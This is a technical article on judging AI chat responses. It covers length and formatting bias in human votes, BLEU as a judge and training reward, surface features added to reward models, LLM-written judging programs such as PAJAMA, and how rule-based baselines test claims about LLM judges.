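The association for lists drops sharply once the model includes the other features that long, structured answers contain. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but that explains little of the drop. In the full model, length had an association of +8.3%. The largest positive association, +16.8%, was for vocabulary variety, which Zilinskas and colleagues measured as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. This measure is almost unrelated to length.

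The weights also vary with answer length and the number of turns. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one turn and 3.1% after several. A formula with one fixed weight per feature will therefore be wrong for many prompts, even if it is right on average.

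### Association, prediction and cause

An association can be certain and still be of little use for prediction. If two responses are otherwise equal, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is odds of 1. An increase of 8.3% makes the odds 1.083, and the longer response then wins with probability

$$\frac{1.083}{1 + 1.083} = 0.520.$$

With well over 100,000 votes, researchers can be confident that 52% differs from 50%, but a judge that relied on this difference alone would still get nearly half of such pairs wrong. Zilinskas and colleagues' formatting model predicted 63.5% of the votes correctly. Adding length raised that to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%. Accuracy was measured on the same votes used to fit the weights, so it may be slightly lower on new votes.

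Chen and colleagues tested their model on people whose ratings were not used to fit it. It picked the higher-rated response in 65.8% of pairs, partly because its inputs included which language model wrote each response. Information about the individual rater added at most 0.13 points. In later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, the feature weights picked the preferred one in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Responses from the same model are often similar, which makes them hard for any judge to rank, but much of the apparent preference for certain styles is probably a preference for the models that write in them.

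A crude rule can do better than these adjusted figures suggest, because its score also reflects everything that goes with the feature. In a sample of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, picking the longer response matched people's preferences on 65.1% of pairs. Some of those longer responses presumably won because a better model had written them or because they were more complete. But the same rule can't help much on HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels from Anthropic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that preferred responses there averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

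None of these figures shows that length or bold text causes people to prefer a response. Readers may like bold text for its own sake, or better models may use it as part of a clearer answer. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the more popular models format more heavily, which fits both explanations, so correcting a leaderboard for style could remove either a bias or a real difference in quality. Only an experiment that changes the format and keeps the content fixed can separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which hints that length itself matters to some people.

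A score based on length can help choose between existing responses as long as readers tend to prefer longer ones, almost regardless of why they do. The reason matters a great deal when a developer trains a model on the score. If readers prefer longer answers because they are more complete, they won't prefer answers that the model has learned to pad.

### BLEU by hand

Counting features of a response alone ignores what the user asked. Comparing it with a reference answer brings the question back in, because the reference answers that question. The best-known formula for this is BLEU, which researchers published in 2002 for evaluating machine translation. It measures how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in a reference:

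$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the response's single words that match the reference, $p_2$ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A phrase counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't help. With the usual weights $w_n = 1/4$, the second factor is the fourth root of $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$. The brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of a response whose length $c$ is below the reference's length $r$, because otherwise a response could score 1 by copying a single phrase.

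Take the reference "Air scatters blue light more than red light", which has eight words, and ignore capitals.

| Response | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $BP$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light scatters more than red light in air | 8/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Air scatters blue light less than red light | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Air scatters blue light | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

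In the second row, the four fractions multiply to 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2. In the third, every phrase matches, but the response has half as many words as the reference, so $BP = e^{1 - 8/4} = e^{-1} = 0.37$.

The second response has the highest score even though it is false, because it changes only one word of the reference. The first response is correct but puts the same facts in a different order. Adding a second reference can correct this ranking. BLEU then accepts a phrase that occurs in either reference and bases the penalty on the reference closest in length. With "Blue light scatters more than red light does" as the second reference, the first response matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 four-word sequences, which raises its score to 0.75. The false response gains no matches and stays at 0.50.

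### BLEU compared with people's votes

Researchers had long considered BLEU unsuitable for open-ended text, where good answers can share few words. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested that view on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for one of two responses. They excluded ties and very short or long texts, drew 900 conversations, and had nine language models answer the same prompts to provide references. Because some models refused some prompts, only 889 conversations had all nine references. They scored both responses in each conversation with BLEU and counted the higher-scoring one as preferred.

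| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

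The last row has two figures because the paper's introduction gives 75.6% and its main text gives 77.6%. BLEU with five references is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind the larger reward model. The main text gives both reward models' scores together and puts the larger one ahead, so 77.6% may be the better figure, but nothing in the paper confirms this. With 889 pairs, the sampling error for each judge is about plus or minus three points. BLEU came close to a good reward model, but calling them equal would be too strong.

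Compared with the word count, BLEU's lead of about nine points is harder to explain as luck. An example from Chang and colleagues shows where the lead can come from. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response scored 0.18. Like the reference, it labeled both languages and gave 6.1 billion in the Ukrainian part. The other response gave wrong figures and scored 0.10. BLEU needed both its brevity penalty and its phrase matches, since neither alone agreed well with people's judgments.

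A reference can also work poorly because of its length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models tested, yet its references did worse than Claude's. They were 4.5 times as long as the responses being scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, agreement fell as this difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). A developer generating references for BLEU should therefore ask the model for answers of about the expected length.

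Other overlap scores did about as well as BLEU. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the response, while BLEU measures how much of the response appears in the reference. BERTScore compares word embeddings, so it isn't rule-based.

Chang and colleagues also averaged BLEU with a reward model. The two use different scales, so they first standardized each score across all examples:

$$\text{combined} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_B - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \frac{s_R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}\right),$$

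where $s_B$ and $s_R$ are a response's BLEU and reward-model scores, $\mu$ is the mean of each kind of score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Even with a single reference from Claude, the average agreed with people more often than either score alone. The two judges must therefore make partly different mistakes.

BLEU was weakest on mathematics and reasoning. On a larger set of 18,219 conversations, it came closest to the reward models on writing and code and fell well behind on mathematical prompts. Two correct solutions can use different symbols and steps, and BLEU scores an answer of 12 much like an answer of 13 if the surrounding words are the same. Its standard way of splitting text into words also works badly on equations and on languages written without spaces.

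### Where the reference gets its knowledge

The code that computes BLEU contains no facts about population figures or physics. Any such facts that affect the score come from the model that wrote the reference, which is why BLEU did more than 11 points worse, and fell below the word count, when a very small model replaced a strong one as the reference writer. BLEU is still a rule-based judge, but its scores here depend heavily on a language model's earlier output.

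Generating the references costs money, but only once per prompt. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for 50,000 references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $23 for the same number from DeepSeek-V3. Scoring is then fast: a fast version of BLEU took 0.0008 seconds per example, compared with 0.039 for the smaller reward model. A team that repeatedly tests new versions of an assistant on the same prompts can reuse the references. But each new prompt needs a new reference, so a team scoring a stream of new prompts might as well have the strong model judge the responses directly. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with reward models but not with Claude as an LLM judge, so their result doesn't show how closely BLEU matches Claude's judgments.

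The age of the data probably helped BLEU too. The votes date from 2023 and the references from 2025, so BLEU measured how closely each response resembled a much stronger model's. When the responses are as good as the references, a difference in wording may no longer indicate a difference in quality. A developer comparing today's best models would need to test BLEU again before relying on the 74.2%.

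### Training a model on BLEU

A score that agrees with past votes may still be unsafe to train on, so Chang and colleagues tested BLEU as a training reward. They started with 50,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with its group's average and makes the better responses more likely. One version used BLEU as the reward, and another used the smaller reward model. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to reproduce the reference answers.

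The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the LLM judge.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuned on references, same number of steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved every model, and the results were either slightly better than with the reward model or at most 2.4 points worse. Random rewards gave 35.3 for the larger Qwen model and 25.8 for the smaller one, so the gains don't come from the training procedure alone. Fine-tuning did worse than BLEU on both Qwen models after one pass over the data, but better on both when it ran for as many training steps as the other methods. Someone who already has good references may therefore get as much from fine-tuning on them as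 from using them to compute a reward.

The choice of prompts and references mattered more than the choice between BLEU and the reward model. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts. After training on the easiest, it scored 33.4, which is lower than before training. With Gemini's long references, it scored only 34.6. Averaging BLEU with the reward model had improved agreement with people, but training with the average gave a score of 43.9, no better than with BLEU alone.

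An LLM judge scored these benchmarks, so Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained on the reward model. One person found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second person therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, so this is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. Both people were coauthors of the paper, although they hadn't seen the outputs before.

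The evidence on factual accuracy is better. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the model trained on the reward model on an automatic measure of how many of a response's claims are supported. The two tied on the third set. The measure ignores whether the claims answer the question. Training on BLEU also made the Qwen models overuse "Certainly!". The larger model began 27.1% of its responses with it and the smaller one 51.6%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so copying the references can't explain the habit. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had. Training on the reward model had a similar effect with "Sure!".

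### Surface features inside a reward model

Countable features can also serve as extra inputs to a learned judge. Oprea and Bâra (April 2026) took ten language models and trained each to score responses on HH-RLHF, first from the text alone and then with four added features. The score has the form

$$s = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \text{(interaction terms)},$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers by which the language model represents the prompt and response, $f$ holds the four features, and $w$ and $\phi$ are learned weights. The interaction terms let a feature count for more in some texts than in others. The result is a reward model with some readable inputs, not a rule-based judge.

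The best of the ten was a DeBERTa model that its developers had already trained on preferences. The table shows the share of pairs it ordered correctly.

| Inputs | Pairwise accuracy | Source of the added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72% | |
| Text and refusal | 74% | An indicator of refusals |
| Text and length | 75% | A count |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% | An embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
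| Text and toxicity | 78% | A trained classifier from the detoxify library |
| Text and all four | 83% | |

The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses, rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for all ten models. The two most useful features are outputs of trained models, so most of the gain isn't evidence that simple counts help. Length, the only simple count, added three points.

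Even those three points are surprising, given that preferred responses are on average only 16 characters longer. The other features look equally weak on their own. Similarity to the prompt has nearly the same distribution in preferred and rejected responses. The refusal indicator is positive for 72% to 73% of both groups, a share so high that it probably flags many responses that aren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra argue that the features work in combination. For example, extra length might help an explanation and hurt a refusal, so that the two effects cancel in the average. A direct test would be to shuffle the feature values among the responses and retrain the model. If the accuracy stayed near 83%, the features couldn't be the reason for the gain.

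## Judging programs written by a language model

People chose the features for most of the scores described so far, and either people or a regression set the weights. A language model can choose the features, set the weights, and write the code. The judging programs of Huang and colleagues come from PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment), a system built on this idea.

### From ten rubrics to 80 functions

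According to the project page of Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python functions for each of five data sets, eight for each of ten rubrics. Each rubric is a short description of one aspect of quality. The ten aspects are relevance, readability, completeness, signs of factual accuracy, logical coherence, clarity, visible reasoning, expression of uncertainty, formatting and density of evidence.

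Each rubric suggests signs that code can count. A short function can't look up facts, so the rubric for factual accuracy recommends rewarding citations, names, dates and numbers, and penalizing absolute claims and sensational language. Such signs can be weak, as with Chen and colleagues' count of numbers and capitalized words.

Every request also contained ten response pairs from the data set with their correct verdicts, so Claude could see which kinds of responses were labeled better. Claude was asked to write a function that never crashes and gives clearly different scores to good and bad responses. A text comparison then removed functions that were too similar to earlier ones.

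### A judging function by hand

Here is a small function of this kind for the relevance and evidence rubrics.

```python
import re

def judging_function(query, response):
    asked = {w for w in re.findall(r"[a-z]+", query.lower())
             if len(w) > 3}
    words = re.findall(r"[a-z]+", response.lower())
    if not asked or not words:
        return 0.0
    overlap = len(asked & set(words)) / len(asked)
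    reasons = sum(w in {"because", "so", "therefore"} for w in words)
    numbers = len(re.findall(r"\d+", response))
    too_short = len(words) < 15
    return 4*overlap + min(reasons, 2) + min(numbers, 2) - 2*too_short
```

The program gives a response up to four points for repeating the longer words of the question, up to two for using words that introduce a reason, and up to two for including numbers. It deducts two points if the response has fewer than 15 words.

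Suppose the question is "Why should bread dough rest before baking?" Response A is "Resting lets yeast produce gas, so the loaf rises. Leave it for 60 minutes at room temperature." Response B is "Bread dough should rest before baking because rest is important for bread, and baking bread needs dough that has had a rest."

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Question words found | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
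| Points for overlap | 0 | 4 |
| Points for reason words | 1 ("so") | 1 ("because") |
| Points for numbers | 1 ("60") | 0 |
| Deduction for length | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 5 |

If the scores in the data set run from −2 to 8, rescaling gives A 0.4 and B 0.7. The difference is −0.3, so the function votes for B, although B only restates the question. Reducing words to their stems, so that "resting" matches "rest", would raise A's raw score to 2.7 but leave the vote unchanged.

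A function written for the readability rubric might measure the share of distinct words instead. All 16 of A's words are distinct, but only 16 of B's 22 are, so that function would vote for A. Real PAJAMA functions combine more features. Huang and colleagues show one that compares the vocabulary of successive parts of a response to detect when it drifts off topic, and that deducts points for contradictions and for text that breaks off. Claude chose the weights, so they are guesses until somebody tests them on labeled pairs.

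### Thresholds and selection

PAJAMA tests each function on 500 labeled pairs per data set, or 170 for the smallest one. It tries 15 abstention thresholds for each function, from 0 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one with the highest agreement with the labels. Pairs on which the function abstains don't count toward agreement.

This rule favors fewer, more accurate votes. In an invented example, a function with a threshold of 0 votes on all 500 pairs and is right on 310, or 62%. With a threshold of 0.10, it votes on 200 and is right on 140, or 70%. PAJAMA would choose 0.10, although the 300 votes lost at that threshold were right 170 times, or 57%, and so contained some information.

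PAJAMA next discards functions that agree with the labels less than half the time and keeps the best of those remaining. The final committees had 8 to 21 members. A label model estimates each member's accuracy from how the members agree and disagree, and merges their votes into one verdict. Every member abstained on 3.4% of the test pairs, and Huang and colleagues assigned those verdicts at random.

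### Agreement and speed

PAJAMA's verdicts matched the labels on 78.11% of 17,594 test pairs, and it judged 439 pairs per second. The table compares it with some of the LLM judges that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Agreement | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 48.0% | 207 |
| PAJAMA | 78.1% | 439 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 78.2% | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 36 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7% | 9 |
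| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.4% | 23 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 85.7% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8% | 8.8 |

The committee scores about the same as several small LLM judges and well below the best ones. Huang and colleagues put it within eight points of the strongest proprietary judge, which they take to be GPT-5. But GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-5 in the same test, 9.6 points above the committee. They didn't test newer frontier models, which may be further ahead.

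The averages give more weight to the larger data sets. If all five count equally, PAJAMA and Qwen2.5-3B both drop to 76.1%. Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, so every judge in the table probably scores higher than it would on unfiltered conversations.

Speed is the stronger result, though its practical value depends on the size of the job. The functions ran on 24 processor threads and the open models on a single graphics card. At the measured rates, PAJAMA judges 20,000 pairs in 46 seconds. Qwen2.5-3B takes nine minutes and agrees with the labels about as often, while Gemma-4-E4B takes 14 minutes and agrees seven points more often. Most developers with a graphics card would wait the 14 minutes. A million pairs would take PAJAMA 38 minutes and Gemma-4-E4B about 12 hours, and the functions start to look attractive at that size.

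### What each step contributes

When Huang and colleagues repeated the process without the rubrics, Claude's functions became repetitive, and only six to eight per data set remained after filtering and selection. Adding the rubrics back improved agreement by 14.5 points on JudgeLM, 6.7 on Prometheus and 5.1 on MultiPref. It made almost no difference on Preference-700K and lowered agreement by 1.1 points on PandaLM. The committees with rubrics were also larger, so part of the gain may come from having more members.

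Results also depend on which model writes the functions. Functions written by GPT-5.5 were 6.3 points worse than Claude's on Prometheus and 1.1 points worse on JudgeLM. Huang and colleagues also report results for the older GPT-4o, but that comparison is doubtful. Both GPT-4o figures match ones in their 2025 paper, where the JudgeLM figure was the accuracy of a reward model rather than a committee.

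To study committee size, they drew functions at random from the pool, without removing near-duplicates or selecting the best, and averaged the results over the five data sets and five draws.

| Functions drawn | Agreement | Standard deviation across draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 71.1% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 71.4% | 0.6 |

Increasing the committee from 20 functions to 50 barely improves its accuracy. If 49 functions were each right 62% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. The actual committee levels off near 71%, so its functions must often be wrong about the same pairs. This is unsurprising, since they have the same author and all count features of the text.

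The selected committees reached 76.1% with the data sets weighted equally, or 78.1% with the pooled average. Sets of 50 random functions scored five to seven points lower, depending on which average is the right comparison. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the random draws also kept the near-duplicates, and no experiment tests selection and duplicate removal separately. The quality of the pool also matters. The committees written without rubrics went through selection but averaged only 71.0% with equal weights, about the same as the random draws from the better pool.

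Selecting committee members requires labels, but it is unclear how many. Huang and colleagues conclude that labels aren't a bottleneck, because agreement changed by less than about half a point when they cut the labeled set to 5% of its size, or 25 pairs for most data sets. However, they had already selected the committee using the full set, and used the smaller sample only to fit the label model.

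Picking members would be much harder with 25 pairs than with 500. With 25, a function whose true accuracy is 62% would fall below the 50% cutoff about one time in nine, and a useless function would often pass. With 500, the standard error of each function's measured agreement is about two percentage points.

Functions written for one data set worked fairly well on the others. Across the 20 possible transfers, agreement fell by 1.6 points on average, and in 15 of them it stayed within two points of the agreement reached by functions written for the target. The functions from Preference-700K transferred worst, losing 6.9 points on JudgeLM and 5.2 on Prometheus. In every case, the thresholds and members were chosen using the target's own labels. A developer can therefore reuse a library of functions but still needs a few hundred labeled pairs for each new kind of data.

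### The 2025 version and its rising curve

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) were more optimistic about larger committees in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, the first version of PAJAMA. They had GPT-4o write 52 programs under six criteria. On Prometheus, agreement rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with all 52, 5.2 points higher than with a simple majority vote. They reported "the absence of a performance plateau" and suggested that better programs might overtake LLM judges.

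The 2026 curve is flat after 20 functions, but the two curves measure different things. The 2025 curve covers one data set, while the 2026 curve averages five. The 2025 programs couldn't abstain, and a tie counted as a vote for the second response. Some of them called trained language models, for example to detect hate speech or check facts, so they aren't rule-based judges in the sense used here and could add information that word counts don't contain. The 2026 curve is better evidence about plain code because its functions used only light libraries.

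### Reward models trained on the programs' verdicts

The programs can label training data for reward models. In 2026, Huang and colleagues took 20,000 pairs each from Prometheus and JudgeLM and trained Qwen2.5-3B as a reward model, once on GPT-4's labels and once on PAJAMA's. On test pairs from the same data sets, the models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher, with 97.2% against 92.2% on Prometheus and 90.2% against 82.8% on JudgeLM.

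The order reversed on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. Reward models trained with PAJAMA's labels averaged 55.8% against 52.2% when the training data came from Prometheus, and 61.6% against 57.5% when it came from JudgeLM. Both gains are about four points, but none of the four reward models is good, since guessing gives about 50%.

The 2025 experiment used the older programs and trained a different model, Gemma-2B, on 56,000 to 60,000 pairs from the same two sources. The next table compares the two years. The average covers only the three categories that both papers report, so it excludes the 2026 safety category.

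| Training data | Labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 2025 | GPT-4 | 91.9 | 38.4 | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| Prometheus, 2025 | Programs | 75.0 | 40.6 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Prometheus, 2026 | GPT-4 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Prometheus, 2026 | Programs | 79.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| JudgeLM, 2025 | GPT-4 | 95.3 | 48.7 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeLM, 2025 | Programs | 66.8 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 56.6 |
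| JudgeLM, 2026 | GPT-4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 57.3 |
| JudgeLM, 2026 | Programs | 67.9 | 44.5 | 72.9 | 61.8 |

In 2025, GPT-4's labels beat the programs by a wide margin on Chat and Reasoning, and the programs won only on Chat Hard. On a third data set, PandaLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels won in all three categories.

The change between the two years comes mostly from the models trained on GPT-4's labels, whose averages fell by about 15 points. The averages of the models trained on the programs' labels fell by two points on Prometheus and rose by five on JudgeLM. The 2026 win is therefore largely over a weak baseline. The new base model or the smaller training set may have caused the fall. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model on the same number of pairs with both generations of labels.

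The Reasoning score also warrants caution. Half of it comes from one set of math solutions and half from six sets of programming problems. A small model trained on JudgeLM data with PAJAMA's labels scored 97.5% on the math set, compared with 83.0% when trained with GPT-4's labels. On the programming sets both versions averaged 47% to 48%, slightly below chance. The model trained with PAJAMA's labels may therefore have learned some regular difference in how the right and wrong math solutions look.

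### What the programs cost

The 80 functions cost $7.21 for Prometheus and $6.49 for JudgeLM. Huang and colleagues estimate that labeling the 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would cost $364 and $296, respectively, so they describe PAJAMA as 45 to 50 times cheaper.

This figure leaves out the labels that PAJAMA needs for calibration. At GPT-4's price of about 1.8 cents per pair on Prometheus, 500 labels add $9, which brings the total to about $16 and the ratio to 22. Human labels would cost more. The functions pay for themselves after about 400 pairs, or 900 if the calibration labels are included. The 2025 programs cost $0.053 in total, but they came from a weaker model whose prompts contained no examples.

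GPT-4 is also an expensive judge to compare with. Qwen2.5-3B matches PAJAMA's agreement with no API bill, though it needs a graphics card.

### Limitations that Huang and colleagues acknowledge

Huang and colleagues accept that the committee can only be as good as the model that writes it, and that its functions may inherit the model's biases. They argue that readable code makes these biases easier to find and correct, and they tested this by having a coding agent revise the functions. They say PAJAMA suits responses "that admit relatively direct evaluation" and may fail on complex reasoning.

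For hard cases, the paper proposes passing doubtful pairs to an LLM judge or training a reward model on the programs' verdicts. It claims that such a reward model "outperforms frontier models on reasoning and safety categories". The experiment doesn't support that claim, because it compared two small reward models, one of them trained on GPT-4's labels, and didn't test GPT-4 itself.

### Rival methods

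Huang and Sala also coauthored *CARE* (2026), a method for merging judges' scores. The paper adds 30 generated programs to ten LLM judges to test how well the method handles more noise.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates LLM judges for a task, adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics, and uses regression to keep the ones that best predict human ratings. In 25 runs it recommended 125 metrics, of which 103 were newly generated judges, 20 were existing reward models, and at most two were simple formulas. This is only indirect evidence about PAJAMA, because by default AutoMetrics doesn't generate code as an alternative to the LLM judges.

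*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) starts from a rubric written by people. It has three language models translate each criterion into a Python function, then adds up the functions' scores. Code can express conditions that a plain checklist can't. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can penalize a response that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. Many of the generated checks are simpler. To score the quality of arguments, GPT-5.5 wrote lists of words such as "because", "according to" and "critics".

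For every benchmark, each of the three models wrote three versions: one without extra tools, one that could call two popular language-processing libraries, and one that could call a wider range of text-processing tools. The table shows how often these nine versions picked the better response.

| Benchmark | Pairs | GPT-5.5 judging directly | Best version | Mean of nine | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
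| HealthBench | 255 | 64% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| HelpSteer | 300 | 79% | 75% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgQuality | 94 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 67% |

The best versions look competitive on two benchmarks, but a different model wrote the best one on each, and nobody could have known in advance which to use. On ArgQuality, the best version beat GPT-5.5 by only one pair out of 94. On the medical questions, the typical version did no better than guessing, though counting ties as errors lowers the figures somewhat. Dhole and colleagues did not filter out bad functions by testing them on labeled pairs. The wide spread between versions suggests that such filtering would help, which fits the gap between PAJAMA's selected and random committees.

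In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, the same group (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) then had Claude Opus 5.5 write three new programs of about 70 lines for each search query, to grade how relevant documents were to it. They used labels by trained assessors as the standard. A document's final grade was the mean of the three programs' grades, rounded down, so grades of 1, 0 and 1 had a mean of 0.67 and gave a final grade of 0.

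Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On three collections of short passages, the programs scored 0.48 to 0.65, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an LLM judge. On two collections of longer documents, the programs were clearly worse, scoring 0.39 and 0.51 to Sonnet's 0.48 and 0.68. Programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, were significantly worse.

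The programs' errors resemble the one in the bread example. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained the idea by telling readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge. The human assessor scored it 2 out of 3, but the programs scored it 0. The programs improved a great deal when the prompt included 16 labeled passages per query, reaching between 0.65 and 0.76 on the three passage collections.

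A single program for all queries, the comparison most relevant to PAJAMA, did even worse than a simple classifier that trailed the query-specific programs by 0.20 to 0.47. PAJAMA's functions are also general, since each one applies the same rules to answers about bread, law and Python. Relevance grading is a different task, so the loss may not be the same size, but writing programs for each prompt could plausibly improve on PAJAMA.

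Cost is the obstacle to writing a program for each prompt. Agichtein and colleagues paid $0.17 to $0.49 per query, which was cheaper than an LLM judge only when a query had more than about 200 to 350 documents. A test of AI assistants often has only a few responses to each prompt, so these programs would save money mainly on a fixed benchmark that a team runs on hundreds of model versions.

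## What a rule-based baseline shows about an LLM judge

Reports on LLM judges often go straight from a figure for agreement with people to the conclusion that the judge measures quality. Written out for a judge with 75% agreement, the argument is:

1. The judge picks the same winner as people on 75% of pairs.
2. People's choices reflect quality.
3. A judge that couldn't assess quality would score well below 75%.
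4. Therefore, the judge assesses quality.

An LLM judge's 75% agreement with human raters is good evidence that it assesses quality only if a judge that ignores quality would do much worse. An agreement study measures only the 75%, while a rule-based baseline tests that assumption. If picking the response with more words reaches 68% on the same pairs, the LLM judge may still be assessing quality, but its 75% is no longer good evidence that it does. The 68% is invented but realistic, since picking the longer response reached 65.1% on Chatbot Arena votes.

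### Whose choices count

No baseline can show whether people's choices reflect quality, which depends on who the people are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found this with 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The scores of one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

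One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. But the crowd's ratings were almost useless for ranking the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, because differences between systems explained only about 1% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The experts could see each other's first ratings before giving their final ones, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, and Narayanan couldn't separate the effects of the two.

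### When length is part of quality

A defender of the LLM judge can reply that longer answers are often better because they contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. A response repeated three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, whereas a rule that picks the longer response would have chosen the repeated version every time. Responses written with a request for detail beat the originals, which beat concise ones.

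So this judge rewarded added information, not length by itself. It is less clear whether readers wanted the extra information. A prompt asking for rich detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%, but GPT-4 was again the judge.

### Same agreement, different pairs

The defender can also point out that two judges with similar agreement may be right about different pairs. A two-by-two table shows whether they are, as in this invented example for 1,000 pairs without ties.

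| | LLM judge right | LLM judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count right | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Word count wrong | 190 | 130 | 320 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement with people is 75% for the LLM judge and 68% for the word-count rule. Of the 1,000 pairs, the rule gets 320 wrong because the shorter response is the better one. The LLM judge is right on 190 of these, or 59%, which is only somewhat better than a coin flip. On the 680 pairs that the rule gets right, the judge is right 82% of the time and wrong on 120, so its net gain over the rule is 70 pairs, or seven points.

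The totals alone couldn't have revealed this. In the next table, all three LLM judges have 75% agreement and the same seven-point gain.

| LLM judge | Both right | Only the rule right | Only the LLM judge right | Both wrong | LLM judge's accuracy on the rule's errors | Same pick as the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows length | 660 | 20 | 90 | 230 | 28% | 89% |
| The example above | 560 | 120 | 190 | 130 | 59% | 69% |
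| Errs independently of the rule | 510 | 170 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 59% |

The defender would be right about the judge in the bottom row, whose accuracy is the same whether or not the longer response is better. The judge in the top row picks the longer response 89% of the time, while people pick it 68% of the time, so it relies too much on length even if length is partly a sign of quality. A team needs no labels to measure how often its judge picks the longer response.

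Sampling error matters more for the gain than for either score. If $b$ is the number of pairs that only the rule gets right, $c$ the number that only the LLM judge gets right and $n$ the total, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

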